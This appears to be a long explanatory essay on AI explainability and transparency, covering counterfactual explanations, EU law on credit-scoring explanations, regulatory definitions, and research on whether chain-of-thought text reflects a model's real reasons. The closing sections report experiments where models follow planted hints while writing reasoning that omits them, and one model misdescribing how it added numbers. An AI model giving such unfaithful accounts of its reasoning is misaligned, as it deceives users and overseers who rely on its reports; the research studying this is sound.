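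The formal definitions don't quite produce this answer. Even in the general version, EX4 requires the person to be unsure of the facts cited, but A is already sure of them. Miller writes that an explanation for someone who knows all the data but not the procedure should describe the procedure and cite no variables, yet the formula for this example also lists the number of legs. What such a person needs is clear enough from both works, but the conditions would have to change before a computer could use them to produce it.

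### What the applicant would have to change

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes a kind of explanation meant for people in A's position. In its example, someone with an income of £30,000 learns that the lender would have offered them a loan if their income had been £45,000. A person given a counterfactual explanation learns that a model returned the output p because certain variables had the values v, and that it would have returned p′ if those values had been v′ and nothing else had changed. Wachter and colleagues want these explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one next time.

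A needed only one change to get the loan, either a higher income or no default. B needed one of those changes and also no high debt. The lender can truthfully tell B that high debt was enough for a refusal, but it will refuse again if B reapplies after paying off only the debt.

The best answer therefore depends on the question as well as the applicant. In the third row, the neighbour has a low income but no default and no high debt.

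| Question | Answer for Applicant A | Answer for Applicant B |
|---|---|---|
| Which facts were enough for the refusal? | Low income and a previous default | High debt alone; also low income and a previous default |
| Which single change would have got me the loan? | A higher income, or no default | None |
| Why did my neighbour get a loan when I didn't? | You have a previous default | You have a previous default and high debt |
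| What can I do before I apply again? | Raise your income | Clear the debt and raise your income |

The last row leaves out the default because nobody can undo one. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, because a single one may mention only something the person can't change, even though another change would also have led to approval. The counterfactual about the default is still worth including for A, who may want to check the lender's records.

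The number of changed features can also be a misleading measure of how much a person has to do. If the lender defines high debt as debts above 40% of income, a large enough pay rise would remove both B's low income and B's high debt. The method of Wachter and colleagues treats features as if they could vary independently. They defend this partly on the grounds that accurate models of how features affect each other are hard to build and to explain to the public.

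The method searches for an input x′ that gets the desired output y′ while staying close to the person's own input x. It looks for the x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f is the model, d measures distance, and λ is the weight on reaching the desired output, y′. The search raises λ until the output is close enough to y′.

The choice of distance measure, d, makes a large difference. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network with 941 weights to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. They looked for changes to these inputs that would have given each of five students an average prediction. With an ordinary measure of distance, some answers were impossible, such as a race of −0.3 on a scale where 0 meant white and 1 meant Black. When the researchers allowed only 0 or 1 for race, one student needed a grade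 average of 8.4. A measure that allows for how much each feature normally varies and favours changing only a few features gave sensible answers. One student needed an exam score of 34 instead of 39. Another, who was Black, needed to be white and to have a score of 33.5 instead of 28.

The last answer is evidence that the network's prediction for that student depended on race. The same network's counterfactuals for the white students never mentioned race. Wachter and colleagues therefore warn that a feature's absence from a counterfactual doesn't show that the model ignores it. Likewise, neither of A's two counterfactuals from the loan model mentions debt, yet high debt alone would have led to a refusal.

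### Finding the answer from outside

Anyone who can submit trial applications can check a counterfactual for the loan model with a single trial. An outsider can also find counterfactuals without seeing the rule. For A, the outsider changes each of the four answers in turn, and two of the changes lead to approval. For B, all four single changes fail, so the outsider tries the six possible pairs, and two of them lead to approval, which makes ten trials in total.

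This approach becomes slow for larger models. If a model has 100 yes/no features and the smallest successful change involves five of them, an outsider who wants to be certain that no smaller change works must rule out 4,087,975 combinations of four or fewer. The search by Wachter and colleagues is much faster, but it uses the model's gradient, which measures how quickly the output changes as each input changes, so somebody with access to the model would normally have to run it. The applicant receives only the result and doesn't need to understand the model's internal logic.

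If transparency means disclosure to the applicant, a model can be explainable to an applicant without being transparent to them. But this conclusion rests on the one case someone has tested. People who receive an explanation usually draw conclusions about other cases too, such as what will happen if their income rises by slightly more than the letter mentioned.

### What one explanation reveals about other cases

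*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) examines when such conclusions are justified. F is the set of all models that a person considers possible, given what they know about how the lender works. F_predict is the set of models in F that agree with the decision the person sees for an input x₀. F_explain is the set of models in F_predict that also fit the explanation the person sees.

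An explanation is non-trivial if it rules out at least one model. To be informative, it has to rule out some pattern of decisions about other people:

Pr[F_explain on S is a strict subset of F_predict on S] > 0

Here S is a random sample of n inputs, and "on S" means looking only at the model's outputs for that sample. An informative explanation has some chance of narrowing down the model's possible decisions on n randomly chosen applicants. If that chance is zero, the person learns nothing more about the sample from the explanation than from the decision alone.

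Günther and colleagues' results apply to features that vary continuously, such as exact incomes, but the loan model illustrates the definition. Suppose A knows only that the lender applies some rule to four yes/no answers. A is refused under 32,768 of the 65,536 possible rules. If A learns that a higher income would have led to approval, 16,384 of those rules remain possible.

A counterfactual for B also leaves 16,384 rules if it names only one application that the lender would approve. If the lender guarantees that no smaller change would have led to approval, B also learns that all four applications with a single change lead to refusal, which leaves only 1,024 rules.

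With continuous features, a single counterfactual tells the applicant much less. Nobody else is likely to have exactly the income, debts and employment history that it describes. If the lender's model could be any continuous function, it might approve an applicant earning £45,000 and refuse one earning £45,100. Günther and colleagues prove that ordinary counterfactuals are uninformative in this situation and find the same problem with three other popular methods. The table lists what makes each method informative again.

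| Explanation | What the person learns | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the person also knows that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | One input that gets a different decision | Any continuous function, or a tree of any depth | The tree's depth is limited; or the score changes at no more than a known rate and the lender reports the counterfactual's score; or no closer counterfactual exists |
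| Gradient | How fast the score changes with each feature at the person's own values | Any differentiable function, even with limited slopes | The slopes are limited and can't change too quickly |
| SHAP | How much each feature contributed | A tree of any depth | The tree's depth is limited |
| Anchor | A rule the person matches, and the share of matching people who get the same decision | A tree of any depth, if the rule has exceptions | The tree's depth is limited; or the rule has no exceptions |

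The four methods fail for similar reasons. If a model's score is a weighted sum of the features, its gradient and one output are enough to reconstruct the model. But if the score can also have tiny wiggles, the gradient at one point can be almost anything while the scores elsewhere barely change. Although SHAP uses more of the model because it averages over many inputs, a very deep tree can still give a finite group of other people any scores and keep the SHAP values the same by adjusting its scores in tiny regions that contain none of those people.

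An anchor is like a sufficient reason that allows exceptions. Suppose a lender tells A that it refuses 99% of people with an income below £35,000 and a previous default. Any few of these people could all be in the 1% it doesn't refuse. If the rule had no exceptions, A could be sure that everyone who matches it would be refused. Günther and colleagues prove that any finite number of gradients, SHAP scores or ordinary counterfactuals is uninformative for the unrestricted models in the table, so collecting more of them doesn't help. The same is true of anchors with exceptions, as long as their rules don't overlap.

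If a counterfactual is guaranteed to be the closest one, the applicant learns mainly which other applications would be refused. If £45,000 is the nearest successful change for someone who earns £30,000, the lender would refuse the same application with any income in between, but the applicant still doesn't know what would happen at £46,000. A limit on how fast the score changes can help answer that. Suppose the lender approves scores above zero, an income of £45,000 gives a score of 0.2, and the score never changes by more than 0.1 per £1,000. The lender must then also approve any income between £43,000 and £47,000, if everything else stays the same. In practice, according to Günther and colleagues, search programs don't guarantee that their counterfactuals are the closest.

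An "uninformative" counterfactual can still be useful, because a person who can reproduce it exactly will get the promised result as long as the lender keeps the same model. The proofs also cover every model in a very large set, including absurd ones that no lender would use. Günther and colleagues leave open whether people could rule out models as improbable rather than impossible, which is closer to how most people reason.

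The definition is easy to satisfy in another respect. A tree of depth 20 can have 1,048,576 leaves, and the proof for trees relies on a counterfactual taking up one more leaf. By that argument, the explanation makes no difference until the sample includes 1,048,575 other applicants. It counts as informative, but it would not help anyone plan a new application. Günther and colleagues say that a good explanation must be informative, but that being informative is not enough.

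These results limit the case for explainability without transparency. An applicant can learn the outcome of one alternative case without knowing anything about the model. But to draw reliable conclusions about similar cases, the applicant needs either some information about the model, such as the tree's maximum depth, or a guarantee about the explanation. The lender can provide either without publishing its rule, so the applicant needs some transparency but not full disclosure.

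### Convincing answers that are false

Even if explainability depends on what a person wants to know, a lender needs to do more than satisfy the person, because a false answer can do that too. Suppose the lender tells A that the loan was refused because of short employment, when that was not the reason. A may well believe this, and it even suggests something A could do.

Miller points out that people use explanations to persuade as well as to inform, and that the person explaining may have different goals from the person asking. If the purpose is to build trust, Miller writes, persuading someone that a decision is correct could sometimes matter more than conveying its true cause, so a less likely but more convincing explanation might be better. Miller also distinguishes an explanation from a justification, which argues that a decision was good without necessarily describing how it was made.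 A lender that wants to keep its customers has a reason to offer justifications and let people take them for explanations.

Faithfulness is a separate requirement that doesn't depend on the user. What A knows and wants determines which true statements are worth making, but not which statements are true. Halpern and Pearl show how to add this requirement to their definition by requiring that the facts cited hold in the actual situation. "A has high debt" then no longer explains the refusal to the clerk, because it is false. For applicants who don't know the rule, the lender's statements about its model must also be true. "Short employment was the reason" fails this requirement no matter how many applicants believe it, and one trial application with longer employment would show that it is false.

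Faithfulness isn't enough either. Günther and colleagues mention an explanation that only repeats the model's output. Such an explanation is perfectly faithful but tells the person nothing. "You have high debt" is more useful to B, but if B has asked what to change, the lender should add: "Even without the debt, we would have refused you because of your low income and previous default."

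## The Austrian credit-scoring judgment and the official definitions

In the European Union, people like Applicant B have a legal right to an explanation if a computer alone made the decision. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions that significantly affect them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of what this phrase requires.

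### A phone contract for €10 a month

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer the judgment calls CK. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which rated her as not creditworthy enough. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to disclose the logic behind the assessment. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that because of a trade secret it did not have to tell her more than it already had.

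The company had told CK her score and that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting." In 2019 an Austrian court found that this was not enough for her to understand the score. CK then asked the city of Vienna to enforce the decision. The city refused, saying the company had met its obligations, although the company had told CK nothing new since the court's decision.

CK challenged this refusal before the Administrative Court in Vienna, which asked an expert what the company had to hand over. The expert listed CK's personal data, the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned to CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert said the company should also provide a list of the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check this information.

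There was good reason to check, because the information CK had received showed that she had very good credit standing, but the actual assessment had led to the refusal. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much the GDPR entitled her to know.

### Why a formula is not enough

The Court of Justice began with the word "meaningful," whose sense varies between the law's language versions. The Dutch and Portuguese versions refer to useful information, the Romanian to relevant information, and the Spanish and Polish to important information. The English and German words can also imply that the information is easy to understand. The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so information that meets only one of them is not enough. It also considered the purpose of the right, which is to help people exercise their rights to contest an automated decision and give their own view of it.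 They can't do either effectively without understanding the reasons for the decision.

The Court concluded that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism works and of its result. The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. A company also can't use the complexity of its calculations as an excuse. This requirement is stricter than the US rules on credit notices, under which a lender can name a factor without saying how or why it counted.

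The full list of a network's weights, which Erasmus and colleagues would accept as part of an explanation, would therefore not satisfy the GDPR.

Disclosure can sometimes pass the test, though. "We refuse anyone who has high debt, or who has both a low income and a previous default" discloses the whole loan model, and most applicants would understand it. The judgment refutes only the general claim that disclosing a model is always enough to explain it. A lender could publish every split in a decision tree of depth 20 and still owe its applicants an explanation.

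### Telling people what would have changed the result

The Court of Justice of the European Union also suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. This resembles a counterfactual explanation. The Court presented it as one possibility and did not require it. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says that such information "could in particular be appropriate."

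This suggestion fits awkwardly with the rest of the ruling, which asks for the procedure and principles actually applied. An outsider can find a counterfactual by trial and error without learning anything about that procedure.

If judges decide that true counterfactuals are enough, a lender could comply while using a large neural network that nobody can interpret. If the lender must also describe how the network arrives at its decisions, it may have to choose a simpler model, because even the developers of the largest networks can't give a full description. The suggestion about different data makes the lenient reading more plausible, but the judgment doesn't discuss neural networks.

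Under either reading, padding an explanation with a factor the rule doesn't use conflicts with the words "actually applied". Suppose a European lender uses the rule "(L and P) or D" and tells Applicant A that the reasons were low income, a previous default and short employment. Zhong and colleagues would count this explanation as faithful, even though the lender applied no principle about employment.

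### Trade secrets

If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data, the Court of Justice requires it to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law generally excluded access if it would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR doesn't allow this, because the interests must be weighed in each case. It also repeated that protecting secrets should not leave a person with no information at all.

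A company can therefore explain a decision without disclosing everything to the applicant. The Court cited official guidelines that say a company doesn't have to reveal its whole algorithm, as long as it finds a simple way to describe its reasons or criteria. But if it wants to withhold relevant information from the applicant, it has to show that information to someone else.

This partly addresses the Vienna court's worry that a company could give false information, because a judge can compare the company's account with its real calculations even if those remain secret from CK. The Court of Justice ruled that the company must explain how it arrived at the assessment that led to the refusal, but it did not adopt the expert's list as a minimum. The Court interprets EU law and does not decide the dispute itself, so it left the Vienna court to determine exactly what CK should receive.

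### Definitions from NIST, ISO and the OECD

In the GDPR, transparency mainly means that the information people receive must be concise, easy to find and easy to understand. A company that sends an applicant a page of equations is therefore not transparent, even if it has hidden nothing. Other official texts use the word differently.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework treats transparency, explainability and interpretability as distinct characteristics that support each other. Transparency is the extent to which information about a system and its outputs is available to the people who interact with it, and it can show what happened. Explainability concerns how the system made a decision, and interpretability concerns why it made that decision and what the output means for the user.

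In Applicant A's case, a model refused the application (what happened) after adding up 5 points and comparing them with a threshold of 4 (how). The reason might be that people with a low income and a previous default often fail to repay (why). Someone could know any one of these without the others, so under NIST's definitions no property implies another. NIST's definition of "interpretability" concerns the meaning of a model's output, whereas Rudin's concerns the form of the model.

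The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its partner organization, the IEC, define AI terms in the standard ISO/IEC 22989 (2022). A system is explainable if it can express the important factors behind its results in a way humans can understand. It is transparent if appropriate information about it is available to the relevant stakeholders. Under the definition of explainability, the sentence "You have a low income and a previous default" could make the loan model explainable to Applicant A, even if the lender keeps the rule secret.

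An earlier ISO/IEC technical report on testing AI systems, TR 29119-11 (2020), defines transparency as the level of access to a system's algorithm and data, which is closer to pure disclosure. The K2-Horizon models are highly transparent in this sense, whether or not anyone can understand their parameters.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) covers "transparency and explainability" together in one of its AI principles, adopted in 2019 and revised in 2024. Under this principle, organizations should help people understand AI systems in general and tell them when they are dealing with one. Organizations should also give plain information about the factors or logic behind an output, but only "where feasible and useful." A lender could use that qualifier to argue that its model is too complicated to explain, but the same argument fails under the GDPR after the Austrian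 case.

### Several meanings in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act uses "transparency" in at least three ways. In recital 27, part of the Act's non-binding introduction, transparency includes explainability. It means developing and using AI systems in a way that allows appropriate traceability and explainability, telling people that they are dealing with AI, and informing them of their rights.

The binding articles are narrower. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*, a high-risk system must be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output." Deployers are organizations that use a system, such as a bank that buys a credit model. Under RGPD's *Article 13*, the developer must also supply instructions that deployers can understand. Giving a bank 2.8 trillion weights alone would not meet these requirements. But the article concerns the bank's understanding,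 and a bank that can interpret every output may still tell its applicants nothing about them.

In Article 50, transparency means giving notice that AI is involved. As the European Commission summarises it, developers must ensure that people know when they are interacting directly with AI, and must mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. Organizations that publish deepfakes must inform the people who see them. The duty covering chatbots requires telling users that the chatbot is an AI system, but not explaining how it works.

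The right to an explanation is separate from all of these. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role that a high-risk AI system played in a decision about them, and of the main elements of that decision. The right applies only when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

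This right can apply when a bank employee makes the final decision using a model's output, whereas the GDPR right in CK's case applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing. But Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. It may therefore have limited practical effect alongside the GDPR, according to a commentary published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society.

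### Which duties apply in December 2026

In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the Act's rules for high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to missing technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. The position in early December 2026 is as follows.

| Duty in the AI Act | Status |
|---|---|
| Transparency duties for developers of general-purpose models, such as large language models (Article 53) | In force since August 2, 2025; models already on the market by then have until August 2, 2027 |
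| Telling people that they are interacting with AI or seeing a deepfake (Article 50) | In force since August 2, 2026 |
| Marking AI-generated content for detection by software (Article 50) | In force since August 2, 2026, and since December 2, 2026, for systems that were already on the market |
| Making high-risk systems interpretable to deployers in areas such as credit, employment and education (Article 13) | Postponed from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027 |
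| The same duty for high-risk systems in regulated products (Article 13) | Postponed from August 2, 2027, to August 2, 2028 |
| Explaining individual decisions to the people affected (Article 86) | Date not postponed, but probably little or no effect yet |

The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists the dates for general-purpose models, and the National Law Review confirms that credit assessment is one of the postponed uses.

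Article 86 is the provision whose practical effective date is hardest to determine. It belongs to a different chapter from the postponed rules, and the amendment changed neither its wording nor its starting date of August 2, 2026. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027.

As amended by the European Parliament and Council, the Act generally covers a high-risk system that was on the market before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this exempts every credit model now in use from Articles 13 and 86. A bank that starts using a model before December 2027 and never changes its design significantly might never have to meet either duty. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. For now, a refused applicant in the EU has to rely mainly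 on the GDPR.

Developers also lack an official standard for deciding when a system is "sufficiently transparent." Regulators presume that developers who follow the EU's harmonised standards comply with the matching parts of the Act. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, only one such standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

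### Transparency as publishing documents

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations and is strictest for those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report that gives basic facts about the model, such as its intended uses, and summarizes their risk assessments.

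The companies may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from the published documents, but they must describe and justify the redactions. They don't have to release weights or explain individual outputs, so a developer could comply fully without knowing how its model produces them. Kimi K3 is transparent in the opposite way, because anyone can download its weights, but the weights don't show how its developer assesses risk.

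The table compares how these texts relate transparency to explainability.

| Text | Meaning of transparency | Relation to explainability |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, as the Court of Justice interprets it | People receive concise and intelligible information | An explanation must be transparent in this sense |
| NIST framework | Information about a system and its outputs is available | Stands beside it |
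| ISO/IEC 22989 | Appropriate information is available to stakeholders | Stands beside it |
| ISO/IEC TR 29119-11 | People have access to the algorithm and data | Disclosure only |
| OECD principles | Organizations disclose meaningful information | Includes it where feasible and useful |
| AI Act, recital 27 | Traceability, explainability and notice | Includes it |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Deployers can interpret a system's output | Includes understanding by deployers, but not by the people affected |
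| AI Act, Article 50 | People know that AI is in use | Disclosure only |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Does not use the word | A separate right to an explanation |
| SB 53 | Companies publish safety documents | Disclosure only |

### Complying without anyone understanding

A company can meet the definition of transparency in several of these texts even if nobody outside it understands its decisions. For example, a bank might announce that it uses AI, buy its model from a developer that publishes long safety documents, and give applicants a short notice about "automated processing." Each step satisfies at least one definition of transparency, but a rejected applicant would still not know why the bank had refused them.

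CK's dispute is an example of this risk. The city of Vienna accepted that Dun & Bradstreet had met its obligation, even though the company had offered only a phrase about equal weighting and a score that contradicted the refusal. The European consumer organisation BEUC warns in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that without clear guidelines, the new right in the AI Act could also become "a purely formal obligation."

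BEUC wants companies to give explanations without being asked, and to justify any refusal within a short deadline. It argues that the Austrian judgment should guide the interpretation of Article 86, partly because it believes both laws use the phrase "meaningful information," but Article 86 refers to "clear and meaningful explanations." BEUC's stronger argument is that the Court derived the right to an explanation from its purpose, which is to help people challenge decisions. People also have a right to complain under the AI Act, and they can't use it well if they don't know what went wrong.

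The main reply to the complaint about mixed vocabulary is that different people need different information, so the duties should differ. An engineer who maintains the loan model needs the code, while an applicant contesting a refusal needs to know about the default on record. BEUC partly agrees, describing the explanation rights in different EU laws as complementary safeguards. It quotes the legal scholar Kaminski, who observes that people need to see errors to use a right to correct them, and need to see which factors a decision used to exercise a right against discrimination.

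This reply also exposes a weakness in BEUC's own proposal that explanations should help consumers recognise biased data, poor validation or missing human oversight. A letter to Applicant A can truthfully give low income and a previous default as the reasons without containing any sign of these failures. Finding them usually requires records about many applicants and about how the developer built the model, which a regulator can demand and analyse much more easily than an applicant can.

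But dividing the information among audiences works only if each audience receives its share and somebody checks that the parts agree. The Court of Justice provided for this by giving the applicant a short explanation and letting a judge see the secrets behind it. By February 2025, more than five years after the first court ruled in her favour, an authority, two Austrian courts and the Court of Justice had dealt with CK's case over a €10 phone contract. The Vienna court still had to decide what the company must tell her.

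## Written reasoning that may not be the model's reasons

A lender that used a large language model could send every refused applicant a page of reasons in plain English at almost no cost. Current language models usually write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Suppose the lender gives such a model its policy, "refuse if (L and P) or D," and Applicant A's file. The model writes that A has a low income and a previous default, that the policy is to refuse anyone with both, and that the lender should therefore refuse the loan.

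The reasoning that a model writes before its answer is itself an output of the model, and it can be wrong about how the model reached its decision. It seems to provide transparency, interpretability and explainability at once, because it shows steps between the question and the answer, people can read it without technical knowledge, and it gives reasons for the decision. It also looks more trustworthy than an explanation that someone constructs afterwards, because the model writes it before the answer.

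### Why writing things down helps a model

The written reasoning does sometimes affect the answer. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on how language models reason. A model processes each token with a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent steps it can carry out before it produces the next token. If it writes down an intermediate result, it can use that result later. For example, under the parity rule, a lender refuses anyone who answers "yes" to an odd number of questions. In theory, a standard model can't apply this rule to lists of every length without writing anything, but it can if it keeps a written record of whether the count so far is odd or even.

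The written steps are part of the calculation on a task like this, but they may not be on other tasks. Pan and colleagues also describe experiments in which models solved complex problems after producing only dots instead of reasoning. Each dot gives the model another pass through its layers, so writing can improve an answer even when the text is meaningless. In a comparison across 20 benchmarks, chain of thought helped mainly with mathematics and symbolic logic. If a model could have answered just as well without writing, its answer may not depend on the text.

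### Four conditions for a faithful account

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that a chain of thought is not enough to explain a model's output unless someone verifies it. They define an explanation as an account of why and how the model produced an output. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes, possibly in simplified form, what caused that output inside the model. They use "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeably to mean how feasible it is to get faithful explanations of the model. By this definition, a clear text that misdescribes the computation doesn't make a model explainable.

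They set four conditions for a faithful chain of thought:

- **Causal relevance.** Each step makes a difference to the answer. If someone changed "has a previous default" to "has no previous default" in the text and the model still refused A, that step would be irrelevant.
- **Causal dependence.** The answer depends on the written reasoning. This condition fails if the model had other grounds for its answer and the text only rationalises it.
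- **Completeness.** The text includes every critical cause of the answer, though it can leave out minor details of the computation.
- **Soundness.** The reasoning meets the relevant standards, such as those of logic or law.

Soundness doesn't fit well with the other three conditions, because it concerns whether the reasoning is good, not whether the report of it is true. Barez and colleagues say that soundness isn't strictly required, because a model can itself reason incorrectly, yet they also call the four conditions jointly necessary. Suppose the lender's model writes that it used the points score, added 2, 2 and 1 to get 6, and refused A because 6 is above the threshold. If the model did this, the text reports its reasoning faithfully even though the arithmetic is wrong.

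### Hints that change the answer

Much of the evidence that a model's chain of thought may not give its actual reasons comes from experiments with planted hints. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably influenced it, so the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

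Barez and colleagues describe an early experiment by Turpin and colleagues, who arranged the options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often then chose that position even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. The models wrote detailed arguments for the wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern.

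In early 2025, Chen and colleagues tested newer models by putting an answer in the prompt as a hint, such as "the answer is C." Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Chua and Evans used different tests and found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which had less training in reasoning. DeepSeek-R1's two results show how much the rate depends on the test. None of these models is current, so the percentages are weak evidence about the models people use in late 2026.

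Researchers at Anthropic gave a model a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation in which a cosine came out as 0.8, which led to 4. The researchers' analysis of its internal features showed that it had worked backwards from the hint, choosing 0.8 because that would produce 4.

For the lender, the equivalent would be a note in an applicant's file. Suppose the applicant's only problem is a low income, so the policy would approve the loan, but a branch manager has written, "I'd turn this one down." The model refuses the loan and writes two paragraphs about the risks of low incomes. If it would have approved the loan without the note, its explanation leaves out the note that changed the decision.

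### Adding 36 and 59

Models can also give a wrong account of how they solved an ordinary problem. Anthropic's researchers examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. According to Barez and colleagues, the model combined features that calculate sums with features that work like a lookup table, such as one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When the researchers asked how it had reached the answer, the model described the school method of adding digit by digit and carrying the 1.

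Barez and colleagues treat this as a failure of completeness, because the description leaves out the lookup table. But if the model never carried a 1, the description is also false. The model gave this description after answering, so it is not strictly a chain of thought. The example shows that a model can give a fluent and mistaken account of its own method, but not how often this happens in reasoning that comes before an answer.

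Other mistakes are visible in the text. A model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 cm might calculate the third side as 16 cm, then use the correct value of 13 cm a few lines later without mentioning the change. It gives the right answer, 30 cm, but a reader who followed its written steps would get 33 cm and couldn't tell where the 13 came from. Barez and colleagues call this silent error correction.

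Barez and colleagues think mismatches between a model's written reasoning and its actual reasons arise partly from how language models work. A model runs many calculations at the same time, and more than one of them may be enough to produce the answer, while a text usually presents a single line of argument. When researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from an explanation of why the square root of 144 is 12, the model still answered 12. Barez and colleagues conclude that the step was not causally relevant.

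That conclusion may be too strong. Deleting "high debt" from Applicant B's reasons wouldn't change the refusal either, but it would be odd to say the debt was irrelevant. When deleting a step doesn't change the answer, the other steps may have been enough to produce it. Barez and colleagues mention another weakness of the test. An edited text can be unlike anything the model would write, so the model's answer may change only because the text is strange.

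### How many papers rely on written reasoning

Barez and colleagues also examined how often researchers treat chain of thought as a way to interpret models. They collected 1,000 papers from April 2024 to June 2025 that mentioned the technique in their abstracts, and used GPT-4o to classify excerpts from them. In 18.6% of the papers, a method depended on the written reasoning being a true account of the model's computation, for example because the researchers diagnosed errors by reading it. Another 3.1% relied on it for safety or to argue that a system was ready for use. The claims in these papers, 21.7% of the total, would fail if the reasoning were unfaithful.

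The share was higher in medicine (14 of 35 papers) and autonomous robots (14 of 37), and about average in law and finance (3 of 13). These groups are small, so the shares could easily differ in another sample.

The overall figure may be too high. A person classified 100 of the papers without seeing GPT-4o's labels and disagreed about ten that GPT-4o had counted as relying on faithful reasoning. If GPT-4o counted about 22 papers in that sample, its average per 100, and missed none, the true share would be nearer 12%. Most of the disputed papers used chain of thought in their methods without explicitly claiming that it made a model interpretable. Some may still need the chain of thought to be faithful, so the true share depends partly on what counts as relying on faithful reasoning.

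### Is an account that omits the hint unfaithful or just incomplete?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) reply to an earlier version of the paper by Barez and colleagues. They argue that written reasoning can leave out a hint and still be faithful, because any short description of a large computation has to omit something. They don't claim that all written reasoning is faithful.

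Zaman and Srivastava first repeated the hint experiments on three small models. One hint attributed a certain answer to a Stanford professor, another put the answer in the prompt's metadata, and a third marked it with black squares. When a hint changed the model's answer, the written reasoning omitted the hint at least 80% of the time. They then ran other tests on the reasoning that omitted the hint.

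In one test, they replaced the whole text with three dots and counted the text as faithful if the answer changed, because the model had depended on it. More than 20% of the silent texts passed in many of the settings, and up to 60% in one. In another test, they adjusted the model's weights to make it "unlearn" one reasoning step at a time, and counted a text as faithful if unlearning any step changed the answer. For one of the models, at least half of the texts they could test this way passed in every setting. But they had the model answer without writing out any reasoning, so the test shows that the model relied on something related to the step, not that writing the step affected the answer.

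They also measured how much of a hint's influence passes through the text. Let x be the question, x_h the question with the hint, c the reasoning written without the hint, and c_h the reasoning written with it. If p is the probability that the model gives the hinted answer, then, averaged over many questions,

direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 10% when the model sees no hint and uses reasoning it wrote without one. If the hint is added but the reasoning stays the same, the probability rises to 40%, a direct effect of 30 percentage points. If the hint is removed but the model uses the reasoning it wrote with the hint, the probability is 35%, an indirect effect of 25 points. In the experiments with the professor hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on every task. Reasoning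 that never mentioned the professor still made the professor's answer more likely.

This is good evidence that the text is not always an afterthought, but weaker evidence that it is a good explanation. In the loan example, the manager's note could lead the model to write about the risks of low incomes, which could then lead it to refuse. The text would be a cause of the refusal, but the applicant still wouldn't know that the note started it.

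Zaman and Srivastava also argue that if a text omits a hint only to save space, generating more texts should eventually produce one that mentions it. They had each model generate 128 texts per question. With the professor hint, one model mentioned the hint at least once in 16 attempts almost 90% of the time. The other two small models stayed below 50%. With the metadata and black-square hints, extra attempts made little difference.

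A high score on this measure doesn't require many texts to mention the hint. If each text has a probability q of mentioning it, the chance of at least one mention in k texts is

1 − (1 − q)^k

With q = 13% and k = 16, this is about 89%, even though the hint is absent from 87% of the texts. Zaman and Srivastava argue that the steady rise with more attempts is evidence against chance mentions, but the formula gives a rising result for any q above zero. The difference between the hints is more informative because it suggests that models are much more likely to mention a professor than a metadata tag. But a tag mentioned in one text in a thousand would also produce an almost flat line.

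The study used another language model to detect mentions of the hint. In the study's own check, only 36% of the mentions this judge reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. The findings from the dots and unlearning tests held when those tests were repeated on texts that contained none of the hint's words. The repeated-sampling scores are less reliable because they depend directly on the judge's count of mentions.

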